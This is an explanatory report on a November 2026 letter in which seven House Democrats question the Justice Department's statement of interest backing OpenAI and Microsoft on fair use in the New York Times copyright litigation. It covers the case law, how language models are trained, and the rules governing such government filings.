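# The House Democrats' objection to the Justice Department's statement of interest in the OpenAI copyright case

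## The OpenAI copyright case and the law of fair use

In November 2026 seven Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Chellie Pingree of Maine, wrote to Attorney General Todd Blanche to object to a statement of interest that his department had filed in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The US government uses such a brief to give a court its view in a case to which it is not a party. The Justice Department filed this one on 1 September 2026, telling a federal court in New York that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. That position favours the defendants over The New York Times and the other copyright owners who are suing them. The lawmakers questioned how the department came to make the filing and whether outside companies had influenced it. *Scoop* (Fischer, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, described the letter on 17 November while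 it was still circulating, and Pingree announced it two days later in a news release that Targeted News Service carried.

### The litigation

*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (docket number 25-md-3143) is a multidistrict litigation, a set of similar federal lawsuits gathered before one judge for pretrial proceedings. The judge is Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York, in Manhattan. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, identifies two complaints from late 2023 as the prominent early ones. The Authors Guild, an advocacy organisation for writers, sued OpenAI that September for feeding authors' copyrighted works into its models. In December the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, whose Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model.

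Other publishers followed, including the news site The Intercept, which sued in February 2024. *Trump Admin Tells Court* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2024 the judge then overseeing the case dismissed every claim against Microsoft and allowed one claim against OpenAI, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, to proceed. The relevant part of that 1998 law forbids removing identifying information, such as an author's name, from a work. Removing that information is a different violation from copying the work, so a ruling on fair use may not resolve the claim.

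By early 2025 twelve suits were pending in the Northern District of California and the Southern District of New York. OpenAI asked for all of them to go to California. Microsoft was content with either court, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025). The panel, a group of federal judges who decide such requests, chose New York on 3 April 2025, over the objections of many of the authors and news organisations. The suits that moved to New York included those of the writers Ta-Nehisi Coates and Michael Chabon and the comedian Sarah Silverman, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI and Microsoft face joint copyright litigation* (2025) reported. The plaintiffs in all twelve suits alleged that the companies used copyrighted works "without consent or compensation" to train their models, a phrase that Stein (2025) took from the panel in *Case Management Order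 No. 1*.

The plaintiffs fall roughly into a news group and a book group. Besides the Times and The Intercept, the news group includes the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers assert 10.8 million works. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026), reports that the Times emphasizes unfair competition. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft "free-ride on The Times's massive investment in its journalism" and build substitutes for it. The book authors complain more simply that OpenAI took their books to train its models without asking. The companies reply to both groups that the models "learn" from works and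 do not reproduce them.

The accuracy of that reply has been in dispute since the first motions. On 4 April 2025, the day after the transfer, Judge Stein granted some of the companies' requests to dismiss the news suits and refused others, as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported. He let several claims proceed, including those for contributory infringement, which is liability for helping someone else to infringe, in this case the users who get a chatbot to print an article. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reported that he did so because the Times had supplied hundreds of pages of examples and the Daily News dozens more. OpenAI answered that the Times had paid someone to exploit a bug to produce its examples.

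By October 2026 OpenAI could answer the exhibits with its expert's count of 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks filings in AI copyright cases. The exhibits and the count do not really contradict each other, because the exhibits bear on whether the models can reproduce an article when someone tries to make them do it, while the count bears on how often this happens in a large body of conversations. The count also comes from one side's expert and leaves out close paraphrase.

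### How developers build a language model

In an opinion in The Intercept's case, Judge Jed Rakoff (2025) described a large language model as a deep-learning algorithm that can generate human-language text because it was trained on works that humans wrote. Given a string of text, the model predicts what is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until it has produced an answer.

In April 2025 Judge Stein divided the making and use of a model like OpenAI's into stages, each of which can involve copying. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) adopts his account.

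The developer first collects and stores an enormous quantity of text. Storing the text means copying it, so an article on the Times's servers is now on OpenAI's as well. The statement also calls this stage "pre-training", which may confuse readers because engineers normally use that word for the main training run, as OpenAI does in its October brief.

The developer then trains the model, making further copies of the collected works to feed through it. Software converts the text into numbers that can represent the meanings of words and their relations to one another. The model predicts the next piece of each text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal values when the prediction is wrong. After billions of works, those values hold a great deal of information about vocabulary, syntax and facts. The model would still run if the developer then deleted the stored library.

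At the output stage, a user types a request and the model responds, subject to any filters the developer has added. Most responses are new text, but occasionally one repeats a passage from the training material, which the plaintiffs call "regurgitation."

The news publishers also object to retrieval-augmented generation, which does not fit neatly into any of these stages. When a user asks a question, the chatbot looks up articles and gives their text to the model to use in its answer. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) lists this practice alongside training among the uses that the publishers say are unfair. The process does not train the model, so a ruling that training is lawful would not settle whether retrieval is lawful too. The government confined its argument to the training stage.

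The number of stages a court counts can affect whether a developer is liable. In a passage of the April 2025 opinion that appears in *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, Judge Stein counts only two points at which the models implicate the plaintiffs' works, training and output. This treats collecting the works as part of training. A court that treats collection as a separate act can approve the training and still hold the developer liable for its library of copies, as a California court did in 2025.

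### The four factors

A copyright owner in the United States has the exclusive right to reproduce a work and to distribute copies of it. The main exception is fair use, which judges created and Congress wrote into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. Fair use is not infringement, so a defendant who establishes it needs no licence and owes nothing. Congress named some typical purposes, including criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and listed four factors for courts to consider.

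The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. Courts call a use transformative if it has a new purpose or character. A critic who quotes a poem to analyze it is using it in a transformative way, unlike a publisher who reprints it in a gift book. Commercial use counts against a defendant, though not decisively. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court accepted that a parody sold for profit could be fair use, but said that a parody used to advertise a product would get less leeway.

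Courts then look at the nature of the copyrighted work, though this factor rarely decides a case. A novel or a song gets stronger protection than a railway timetable or a report of a council meeting, because copyright covers expression and leaves facts free for anyone to use. In the OpenAI litigation, this factor could favor novelists somewhat more than news publishers, since news articles contain more facts than novels do.

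The third factor is how much of the work the defendant took and how important that part was. Courts do not decide it by quantity alone. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine lost after printing some 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, because they were the heart of the book. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), Google won although it had scanned millions of whole books. The public could search the books but see only snippets, and the appeals court gave more weight to how much text the public could get than to how much Google had copied. Language models raise the same issue, because they are trained on entire works that most users never see.

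The last factor is the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value. The harm that counts is substitution. A harsh review may ruin a play's ticket sales, but the playwright has no claim because nobody reads the review instead of seeing the play. Bootleg recordings of the performance do take the playwright's customers. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said that judges may also weigh the public benefits of the copying under this factor.

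Courts have no formula for combining the four factors and weigh them together in light of copyright's purpose. In practice, the first and fourth matter most. They are often linked, because a new use is less likely to replace the original when its purpose is more different. Most of the legal fight over AI training concerns these two factors.

A court must first identify which use it is judging. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court ruled only on the foundation's licensing of the picture to a magazine and expressed no view on whether Warhol's making it was fair. Similarly, in *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), taping a television programme at home to watch later was fair, but selling the same tape might not have been. This use-by-use analysis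 is why the stages of building a model matter so much legally. A court can judge training without regard to the finished model's outputs if training is a separate use, but has to consider those outputs too if training and output are a single use.

### What courts have decided about AI training

In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training generative models was fair use on the facts before them. Their reasoning differed, and neither ruling gave developers everything they wanted.

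In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Judge William Alsup held that training on their books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). He called the training "transformative—spectacularly so", a phrase the U.S. Department of Justice quotes. However, the authors challenged only the models' inputs, while the news plaintiffs in New York challenge both inputs and outputs.

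Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the deal in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Mills presents the sum as a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material, but this overstates its relevance, because Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training and the company's legal exposure came from the pirated library.

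In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment, a ruling without trial when no material fact is in real dispute. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that he found the use highly transformative, so the authors could win only by decisively showing market harm, and they had submitted no evidence of it. He added that in many cases developers would have to pay, because their models could flood the market with competing books. The government attacks this idea, called market dilution, at length. The law professor Matthew Sag, who agrees with the government on this point, stresses that the passage was dicta, remarks that were not necessary to the result and that no court has to follow.

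Both decisions therefore depend heavily on what the authors argued and what they proved or failed to prove. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* makes the same point. A better-prepared plaintiff could lose before Alsup but win before Chhabria.

The most important later ruling, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, went against the developer. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided the case on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* identifies it as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, the established service, whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each judicial opinion.

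*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), describes how the copying worked. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the passages they marked "great" were most often those Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross then converted the memos into machine-readable form and trained its system on them. The trial judge, Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, had revised his own 2023 decision and granted most of Thomson Reuters's motion, finding that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. The appeals court affirmed because Ross had used the material for a highly similar purpose and had meant to compete directly. Ross had run advertisements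 comparing its platform with Westlaw and charged similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

The ruling can support either side in New York. Montgomery-Reeves emphasized that Ross's product was not generative and only returned passages from existing judicial opinions, which gives OpenAI an obvious way to distinguish the case. A chatbot that drafts emails and translates recipes also differs much more from a newspaper than Ross's product did from Westlaw. But Ross lost over copies made for training, even though its product gave users only text from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. The publishers can cite the case to argue that training alone may infringe when the trained product competes with its source, and the Times says it faces such competition.

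None of these decisions binds Judge Stein. Alsup and Chhabria are trial judges in another state, and the Third Circuit covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Stein sits in New York, which is in the Second Circuit. That circuit's closest precedent is probably *Authors Guild v. Google*, the book-scanning case, which it decided seven years before ChatGPT was released.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
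|---|---|
| December 2023 | The Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft. |
| February 2024 | The Intercept sues the same two companies. |
| 11 February 2025 | Judge Bibas rules against Ross Intelligence in Delaware. |
| 3 April 2025 | The judicial panel sends twelve suits to Judge Stein in New York. |
| 4 April 2025 | Judge Stein dismisses some of the news plaintiffs' claims and lets others proceed. |
| June 2025 | Judges Alsup and Chhabria decide *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. |
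| 15 December 2025 | Judge Stein dismisses two of Ziff Davis's claims and part of a third, and keeps three others that OpenAI had attacked (Stein's opinion in *In re OpenAI*). |
| 1 September 2026 | The Justice Department files its statement of interest. |
| September 2026 | The parties ask Judge Stein to decide fair use without a trial. |
| 29 September 2026 | The Third Circuit affirms the ruling against Ross. |
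| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI and the news publishers file briefs against each other's motions. |
| 6 November 2026 | Judge Stein accepts 56 amicus briefs from outside groups and individuals. |
| 17–19 November 2026 | Axios reports the House Democrats' letter and Pingree announces it. |
| 30 November 2026 | The lawmakers' deadline for a reply from the department. |
| Early December 2026 | Judge Stein has yet to rule on fair use. |

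## What the House Democrats' letter says and asks

Fischer quotes a copy of the letter that was circulating before Pingree sent it, so the final wording may differ in places and more members may have signed. Targeted News Service dates the letter to 19 November.

### The signers

Besides Pingree, the signers of the circulated copy were Becca Balint of Vermont, Deborah Ross of North Carolina, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, and Judy Chu, Jared Huffman and Ro Khanna of California. The headline and opening sentence of Pingree's announcement name only her, Balint and Ross, so those three probably led the effort.

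Chellie Pingree co-chairs the Congressional Arts Caucus. Her office also lists her as the top Democrat on the House appropriations subcommittee for the interior and environment, which also funds the national endowments for the arts and the humanities. During the Appropriations Committee's debate on the 2026 budget, she condemned Republican cuts to the Library of Congress, the Copyright Office's parent institution. Her office publicised her remarks under the title *'An Assault on Knowledge'*.

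Balint and Deborah Ross both sit on the House Judiciary Committee, which oversees the Justice Department and handles copyright bills. The New York case could also affect a bill Ross introduced. According to her office's *Congresswoman Ross Introduces Legislation to Support Independent Musicians and Ensure Fair Negotiations* (2026), the bill would let small independent artists bargain collectively with streaming platforms and developers of generative AI. If courts hold that training is fair use, the musicians would have much less bargaining power.

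Balint's interest may have more to do with the department itself. In April 2026 she joined several senators and representatives in asking the department's acting inspector general, its internal watchdog, for a new investigation of how the department reviews mergers. *Warren, Klobuchar, Lawmakers Press for New Independent Watchdog Investigation into Trump DOJ* (2026), from Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes the group as writing that antitrust enforcement should not depend on "political favors worked out with well-connected lobbyists". The letter to Blanche raises a similar suspicion about a copyright filing, though in milder terms.

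Chu co-founded and co-chairs the House Creative Rights Caucus, according to the Songwriters Guild of America. Khanna is a less obvious signer because he represents much of Silicon Valley, but he introduced a "Creator Bill of Rights" earlier in 2026. Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* (2026) describes it as a House resolution on how Congress should think about protecting creators. The resolution does not have the force of law. Krishnamoorthi's and Huffman's interest is harder to trace to a particular post or bill.

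Seven House Democrats signed the letter, a small number for a letter of this kind. Pingree's office reports that more than 200 House Democrats joined her in opposing a rule on food assistance, and that 73 members of both parties asked for more money for home heating. The list may be short only because she circulated the copyright letter briefly or to a few colleagues. Still, the letter represents the views of a handful of members with an interest in the arts or in the Justice Department, not those of House Democrats as a body.

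No Republican had signed the letter when Fischer reported on it. That is notable because protecting creators from AI companies has support in both parties. Pingree's co-chair on the Arts Caucus, Mike Turner of Ohio, is a Republican. The two led more than 120 members in urging President Trump to restore cancelled arts grants, as her office announced in *Pingree, Turner lead 120+ Reps. in Bipartisan Push to Restore NEA Grants*.

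Republicans have also sponsored legislation on the subject of the lawsuit. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright holders see a developer's training records to find out whether it had used their work. The Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley introduced it with two Democrats in 2025, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran co-sponsored the House version in January 2026. The absence of Republicans from the letter is therefore weak evidence that they agree with the department about fair use. Members of the president's party may find it easier to support a copyright bill than to suggest that his Justice Department is biased.

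### The complaints

The lawmakers' most specific complaint is that they are "alarmed" that the department did not consult the Copyright Office or the Patent and Trademark Office before it filed. The Copyright Office registers works and advises the government on copyright. The Patent and Trademark Office, an agency of the Commerce Department, grants patents and advises the executive branch on intellectual property in general. The complaint does not itself establish that the department had a duty to consult either office.

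The House Democrats state the lack of consultation as a fact, but the public evidence is too limited to confirm it. Their claim matches Fischer's earlier report of 19 September, written with Kerry Flynn, in which unnamed sources said the statement had surprised both offices. The reporters added that the government had not coordinated its position among the bodies that work closely on copyright. Both offices declined to comment, and the department did not respond.

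The report may well be right, but an office can be surprised by a filing even if it was consulted about the subject. A department lawyer might have asked the Copyright Office for its view of AI training months earlier without mentioning a brief, or spoken to one official who told nobody else. The lawmakers could have avoided this problem by asking whether and when the department had consulted the two offices.

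They also ask why the department filed at all, since the administration had previously supported letting the courts decide whether training is fair use. Fischer connects this to the National Policy Framework, the AI legislative recommendations that the White House published in March 2026. In the passage that Giella quotes, the administration says it believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful, acknowledges arguments to the contrary, and "supports allowing the Courts to resolve this issue". The lawmakers assume that a government that leaves a decision to the courts should not then tell a court how to decide, an assumption Blanche could reject without disputing any of the facts.

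The lawmakers write that the unusual filing and the lack of consultation together "raise serious questions about potential bias". The wording is cautious, as is the headline of Pingree's announcement, which refers to "Possible DOJ Bias". Neither accuses a named official or company of misconduct. The lawmakers' inference is also not very strong, because officials who already wanted to help the AI industry might have skipped the two offices because they were in a hurry or expected an unwelcome answer. In that case the department would have handled the filing badly, but no outside company need have been involved.

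"Bias" here could mean that the department favours AI companies as a matter of policy, or that it let particular companies influence what it told a court. The department opens its statement by declaring a strong national interest in "a robust and competitive artificial intelligence industry", so internal records aren't needed to show that it wants the industry to succeed. They could, however, reveal whether OpenAI, Microsoft or a group that they fund contributed to the brief.

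The lawmakers' remaining complaint is that the statement "stands to undermine public trust in the impartiality of the DOJ" and in its ability to represent the nation's interests. This prediction largely depends on their other complaints. If the department did consult both offices and write the brief without outside help, the lawmakers have much less reason to expect a loss of trust.

Fischer also mentions that no career antitrust attorneys signed the statement alongside the senior officials, although they sign many such statements. She takes this from Axios's September reporting and does not attribute it to the lawmakers.

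### Process and copyright law

In the passages Fischer quotes or describes, the lawmakers do not dispute the meaning of fair use. They do not argue that training infringes copyright or that the department misread a precedent. Their sympathy for creators is still clear. In the subheading of a release that Targeted News Service carried, Pingree's office describes the filing as one that "could affect how artists, writers, and other creators receive credit and compensation". Her office also stresses that the case could affect whether AI companies must seek permission to use copyrighted work.

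On 28 September, the news publishers filed a 21-page response asking Judge Stein to give the statement no weight. They argued that the department had ignored the case record and the Copyright Office, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026).

The publishers' point about the Copyright Office is similar to the lawmakers' but distinct. The publishers object to how the department's filing treats the office's views, which anyone can check by reading the statement. The lawmakers' complaint is about whether the department consulted the office, and only the people involved or their records can settle that. A department can consult an office and then leave its views out of a brief, or discuss its published views carefully without contacting it.

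Because the lawmakers keep to questions of process, a member who is unsure whether training is fair use can still support asking who helped write a government brief. This approach also limits what they can achieve. Even if the department admitted that it had consulted only OpenAI, that would not affect whether its reading of *Campbell* or *Google v. Oracle* is correct.

### The requests

The lawmakers ask the department for three things.

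The House Democrats want all drafts of the statement and any other documents the department used to develop it. Drafts could show when the work began, which arguments were added or dropped, whether anyone proposed discussing the Copyright Office's position, and whether any passage came from outside the government. This is the broadest request and probably the hardest to fulfill, since government lawyers rarely hand over their drafts willingly.

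They also ask the department to identify any outside companies and organisations that provided legal analyses, briefing materials or "other communication" related to the statement. This could cover much more than a brief ghost-written by OpenAI. It would include an email from a trade association urging the department to file and, on a natural reading, a message from a publisher urging it not to.

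Schliep (2025), in *Tech-Backed Group Wants DOJ's Help In AI Copyright Cases*, reported in October of that year that a group backed by major technology companies had urged the department to intervene in copyright suits against developers of language models. The department filed its statement about ten months later. The sequence makes the lawmakers' request reasonable, but it does not show that the group caused the filing. Interest groups lobby the government all the time, usually lawfully, and officials may have reached the same view on their own, so a list of names would not settle much by itself. Drafts that closely followed an outside group's memo would be stronger evidence of influence, which is a good reason to ask for both.

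Finally, the lawmakers ask a set of questions about how the department came to submit the statement. They say they want the answers so that artists and creators can have "confidence in the governmental interest in this case". The department filed under a federal law that lets it attend to the interests of the United States in a pending lawsuit, so the lawmakers are in effect asking whether the interest behind the statement was the government's or that of the companies the statement helps.

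The lawmakers asked the department to account for its own conduct. Fischer does not mention any request that Blanche withdraw or correct the statement, or any request for an outside investigation like the one Balint and her colleagues sought from the inspector general in April.

The lawmakers asked for answers by the end of November, which gave the department six working days, excluding Thanksgiving. The department might be able to answer a few factual questions in that time, but even if it were willing, a full search for drafts and correspondence would be difficult. The lawmakers may have chosen the date to get a response while the fair use motions were still pending.

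### The response

The department did not immediately respond when Axios asked it about the letter on 17 November. The deadline passed on 30 November, and no reply had become public by 5 December. Fischer's report also includes no comment from OpenAI or Microsoft, though the lawmakers had addressed their questions to Blanche, not the companies.

The closest thing to an answer came before the letter, in early September, when Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general and one of the lawyers on the statement, defended it on social media. Waldvogel (2026), in *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*, quotes him as saying that the administration would never let the country fall behind its adversaries because of "a plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law". This explains why the department wanted to file, but not whom it spoke to beforehand.

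The department's silence is weak evidence that it had something to hide. Congressional Democrats had complained for months that it ignored their letters. On 1 July a group of senators wrote to Blanche, then the acting attorney general, about dozens of unanswered oversight requests, in a letter that Senator Booker's office (2026) published. In late August House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that he had missed their deadline for answering a letter about department lawyers who misled judges. Both accounts come from the president's opponents, but they suggest that a letter from seven Democrats could easily go unanswered in any case.

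## What a statement of interest is and how the department makes one

The lawmakers object to how the department made its filing, but few published rules govern the practice. Zapana (2017), in *The Statement of Interest as a Tool in Federal Civil Rights Enforcement*, found no published guidelines on when or how the department should file a statement of interest. He searched court records back to 1925 and found 614 cases in which the government had filed one in a trial court without becoming a party.

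The practice is older than the department. In the 1790s private parties sued twice over a French ship, *The Cassius*, and government lawyers filed a "suggestion" that the courts had no jurisdiction because the ship belonged to the French state. For generations the government used such filings only for its own affairs, such as diplomacy, federal property and suits against its officials. Most statements still concern these subjects, but since about 2006 the department has also filed regularly on civil rights and other questions of general policy. Such policy questions accounted for 83 of the 213 cases that Zapana found from 2012 onwards.

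Statements of interest are fairly ordinary, though the one in the OpenAI case may be unusual, as the lawmakers say. Zapana's figures for those last years come to about fifty cases a year, and he thinks he missed some. That is few relative to the number of lawsuits in the country, and Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, writes that the government uses the statements sparingly. The department has also filed in private copyright suits before. In 2006 it opposed a defendant's attempt to have a suit by the record label Fonovisa dismissed, siding with the copyright owner.

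### The statute

The department's authority comes from section 517 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, a single sentence that lets the Attorney General send any officer of the department to "attend to the interests of the United States" in pending federal or state litigation, "or to attend to any other interest of the United States". The wording goes back to the 1870 law that created the department. Section 517 does not mention briefs, but the Third Circuit accepted in 2006 that it lets the government file a statement in any case in which the government has an interest.

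The neighbouring sections put the Attorney General in charge of the government's litigation. Under section 516, only the department's officers, under his direction, may handle a case in which the United States or one of its agencies is a party "or is interested", unless another law provides otherwise. Section 518 gives Supreme Court cases to him and the Solicitor General, the government's chief advocate there, and lets him assign any officer of the department to argue any case in which the United States is interested. Under section 519, he supervises all litigation to which the government is a party and directs the US attorneys, the chief federal lawyers in each district. No federal agency is a party to the OpenAI suits, so the department's role in them depends on whether the government is "interested".

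An agency that disagrees with the Justice Department has little recourse in court. *Assignment Of Responsibilities*, a chapter of the department's internal Justice Manual, says that lawyers for other agencies "may not be heard in opposition to the United States" and traces this rule to Supreme Court decisions of the 1860s. The Copyright Office therefore could not ordinarily have sent its own lawyers to defend its views before Judge Stein. Talking to the department before it files may be such an agency's only chance to affect what the court hears.

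The main legal limit on a statement is that the United States must have an interest at stake, which is easy to show. In a 2015 case about the arrest of homeless people in Boise, Idaho, the department cited its interest in "breaking the cycle of poverty and criminalization". Its interests in the OpenAI case include a strong AI industry, national security and the correct reading of a federal statute, and the last would probably have been enough on its own. Courts also have little basis to question the department's decision to file. As Zapana notes, the federal appeals court in Washington held in 1986 that no statute, regulation or administrative practice "cabins this discretion".

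### Permission and deadlines

In the first footnote of its 2026 statement, the U.S. Department of Justice explains why it did not ask Judge Stein's permission to file it. The department quotes a Florida court, which wrote in *Gil v. Winn Dixie Stores* (2017) that section 517 "contains no time limitation and does not require the Court's leave", and cites similar decisions from Michigan and Ohio. All three decisions come from trial courts in other states, so they do not bind Stein.

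On appeal, the court rules expressly let the government file without permission or the parties' consent. Zapana found no equivalent rule for trial courts, where the argument that the government needs no permission rests mostly on what section 517 leaves out. Lawyers still seem to regard the point as settled. Sag and the law firm Sterne Kessler both say, without qualification, that the government needs no permission.

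Because there is no deadline, the department can file a statement at almost any stage of a case. It has filed one less than two weeks after a complaint and another about eight years into a case, and Zapana found that the filings often surprise the parties. The department filed the OpenAI statement almost three years after the first New York suit, in the same month the parties asked for a ruling on fair use.

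### Other ways for the government to take part

A statement of interest is very close to an amicus brief, the "friend of the court" brief that an outside group files. Zapana treats the two as the same, and the department itself has filed such documents under half a dozen names without explaining the choice. In practice, an ordinary amicus normally needs the trial judge's permission to file, while the department does not. Neither kind of filer can add claims to the case or appeal the result, so if Stein rules for the Times on fair use, OpenAI and Microsoft would have to challenge the ruling themselves. Filing a statement also does not guarantee the government a chance to argue orally. When the department asked to do so in a Pennsylvania case in 2005, the judge refused.

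Intervention would give the government much more control. The government would become a party, able to take a full part in the case and bound by the judgment. It usually intervenes when a case affects its rights so seriously that it might have a claim of its own. A judge must also let it intervene to defend an Act of Congress that a party has challenged as unconstitutional. The fair use dispute is about what the Copyright Act means, so that rule does not apply here. A statement also takes much less work, because the department can file one brief and leave the rest of the litigation to the parties.

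Federal regulations require the Solicitor General to approve every amicus brief that the government files in the Supreme Court or an appeals court. Zapana found no such requirement for trial courts. If the department had waited for the OpenAI case to reach the Second Circuit, the Solicitor General would have had to approve its brief. The 2026 statement does not carry the Solicitor General's name, although the office may have seen a draft. The department also involves other agencies in its decisions about appeals. In its manual, it asks US attorneys who recommend for or against an appeal in a civil case to name "any known interested agencies" in their report.

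### Inside the department

The idea for a statement can come from inside or outside the government. Under the Justice Manual, US attorneys should promptly alert the Civil Division when they learn of a private case that affects federal interests, because the department "may wish to file a brief amicus curiae" on the meaning of a statute. Outsiders can ask for a statement, as the group backed by technology companies did in 2025.

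Copyright cases normally stay with the Civil Division in Washington, whose Commercial Litigation Branch handles infringement suits. A US attorney would not usually act alone on a filing like the one in the OpenAI case. A directive reproduced on the website CustomsMobile requires US attorneys to get approval from the Assistant Attorney General who heads the division for any action in a nonmonetary case that is not routine.

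Ordinarily, then, a lawyer in the Commercial Litigation Branch would draft a copyright statement and the head of the Civil Division would approve it. The local US attorney may have no part in it, since under the manual the division sends that office a copy of any amicus brief it files. The 2026 statement only partly fits this pattern, because it names the division's head but a lawyer from the Associate Attorney General's office signed it.

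The manual gives more guidance on consulting client agencies, meaning those the department represents. Their lawyers supply facts and documents and, if the department asks, comment on draft briefs. US attorneys should tell the Civil Division about "serious differences of views with client agencies" and about important new legal questions. The division is then supposed to work with the agencies towards consistent policies. The Copyright Office was not a client in the OpenAI litigation, so these provisions do not clearly apply to it. Section 517 does not require the department to consult anyone, and the manual's passage on amicus briefs mentions no agency outside the department. The department may have stricter practices that it has not published.

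### Whether a statement speaks for the whole government

Zapana writes that a statement of interest "embodies the formal position of the federal government", which is right as a matter of legal authority. Congress centralised litigation in 1870 partly to make the government take uniform positions in court, or, in the words of the debate, to have "a unity of decision, a unity of jurisprudence". A judge can treat the statement as the position of the United States without asking which offices agreed with it.

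The description is misleading if it suggests that they agreed. In a footnote to the 2026 statement, the department calls the reasoning of the Register of Copyrights "threadbare" and says her view deserves no deference. Sterne Kessler describes this as the government attacking its own Copyright Office. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online collection of case documents, more carefully describes civil rights statements as establishing "the DOJ position" on contested topics. It adds that such statements usually take no position on the facts and offer the judge a framework for assessing the claim. In the OpenAI statement, the department goes further and concludes that training on the Times's articles is fair use.

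### The Google Books statements

The closest comparison is probably the two statements the department filed in the same New York court in 2009 and 2010, in *Authors Guild v. Google*, some years before the appeals court found Google's book scanning to be fair use. Authors and publishers had sued over the scanning in 2005. In 2008 the two sides proposed a class action settlement that would have bound every copyright owner in the class who did not opt out. Google could have sold access to out-of-print books without first asking their owners, paying 63 per cent of the revenue to rightsholders. The settlement needed the approval of the trial judge, Denny Chin.

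According to a cover letter from Clopper (2009), an assistant US attorney, the department's Antitrust Division wrote to the court while it was investigating the settlement, and in July 2009 Chin gave the government until 18 September to present its views. The OpenAI statement refers to no such order and relies on section 517 alone.

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2009) listed William Cavanaugh, a deputy head of the Antitrust Division, and Preet Bharara, the US attorney in Manhattan, for whom Clopper signed. The department asked Chin to reject the settlement as it stood and encourage the parties to keep negotiating. Much of its argument concerned "orphan works", books whose owners nobody can find. Under the settlement, if no owner claimed a book's earnings within five years, the money would go first to the expenses of a new rights registry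 and then to the authors and publishers who had registered with it. The negotiators therefore stood to gain if others they were supposed to represent never came forward. The department also objected that competing publishers were jointly agreeing on prices, and that in practice only Google would be able to sell the orphan works. It suggested that the future sales include out-of-print books only if their owners opted in.

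The parties revised the agreement in November. The following February, the same officials submitted the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2010), in which the department welcomed several changes, including a new fiduciary to look after unclaimed works. It still called the settlement "a bridge too far", because a lawsuit about scanning books and showing short excerpts could not justify a licence to sell whole ones. In March 2011 Chin refused to approve the deal. He too thought it went well beyond the original dispute, and he suggested that an opt-in arrangement would meet many of the objections. Amazon, Microsoft and the French and German governments had also objected, so it is hard to tell how much the department's view influenced his decision.

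The Copyright Office helped with both statements. Marybeth Peters, then Register of Copyrights, told a House appropriations subcommittee that her office had helped the department prepare the first and had done so "once again" with the second (Peters, 2010, *Statement of Marybeth Peters*). She added that, "as in previous years", it had helped with Supreme Court amicus briefs on copyright. Peters was asking for money at the time and had reason to stress her office's usefulness, but the 2009 statement supports her account by citing her views on how the settlement would change copyright law. Neither her testimony nor the two statements mention the Patent and Trademark Office, so of the two offices the lawmakers name, the episode is a precedent for consulting only the Copyright Office.

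If reports that the 2026 statement surprised the Copyright Office are correct, the department did not consult the office as it had in 2009. That would not show that it broke a rule. Consultation was also easier in 2009, when the department and the Register broadly agreed. In 2026 the office had already published an analysis that the department meant to attack, so the department's lawyers could have expected an argument.

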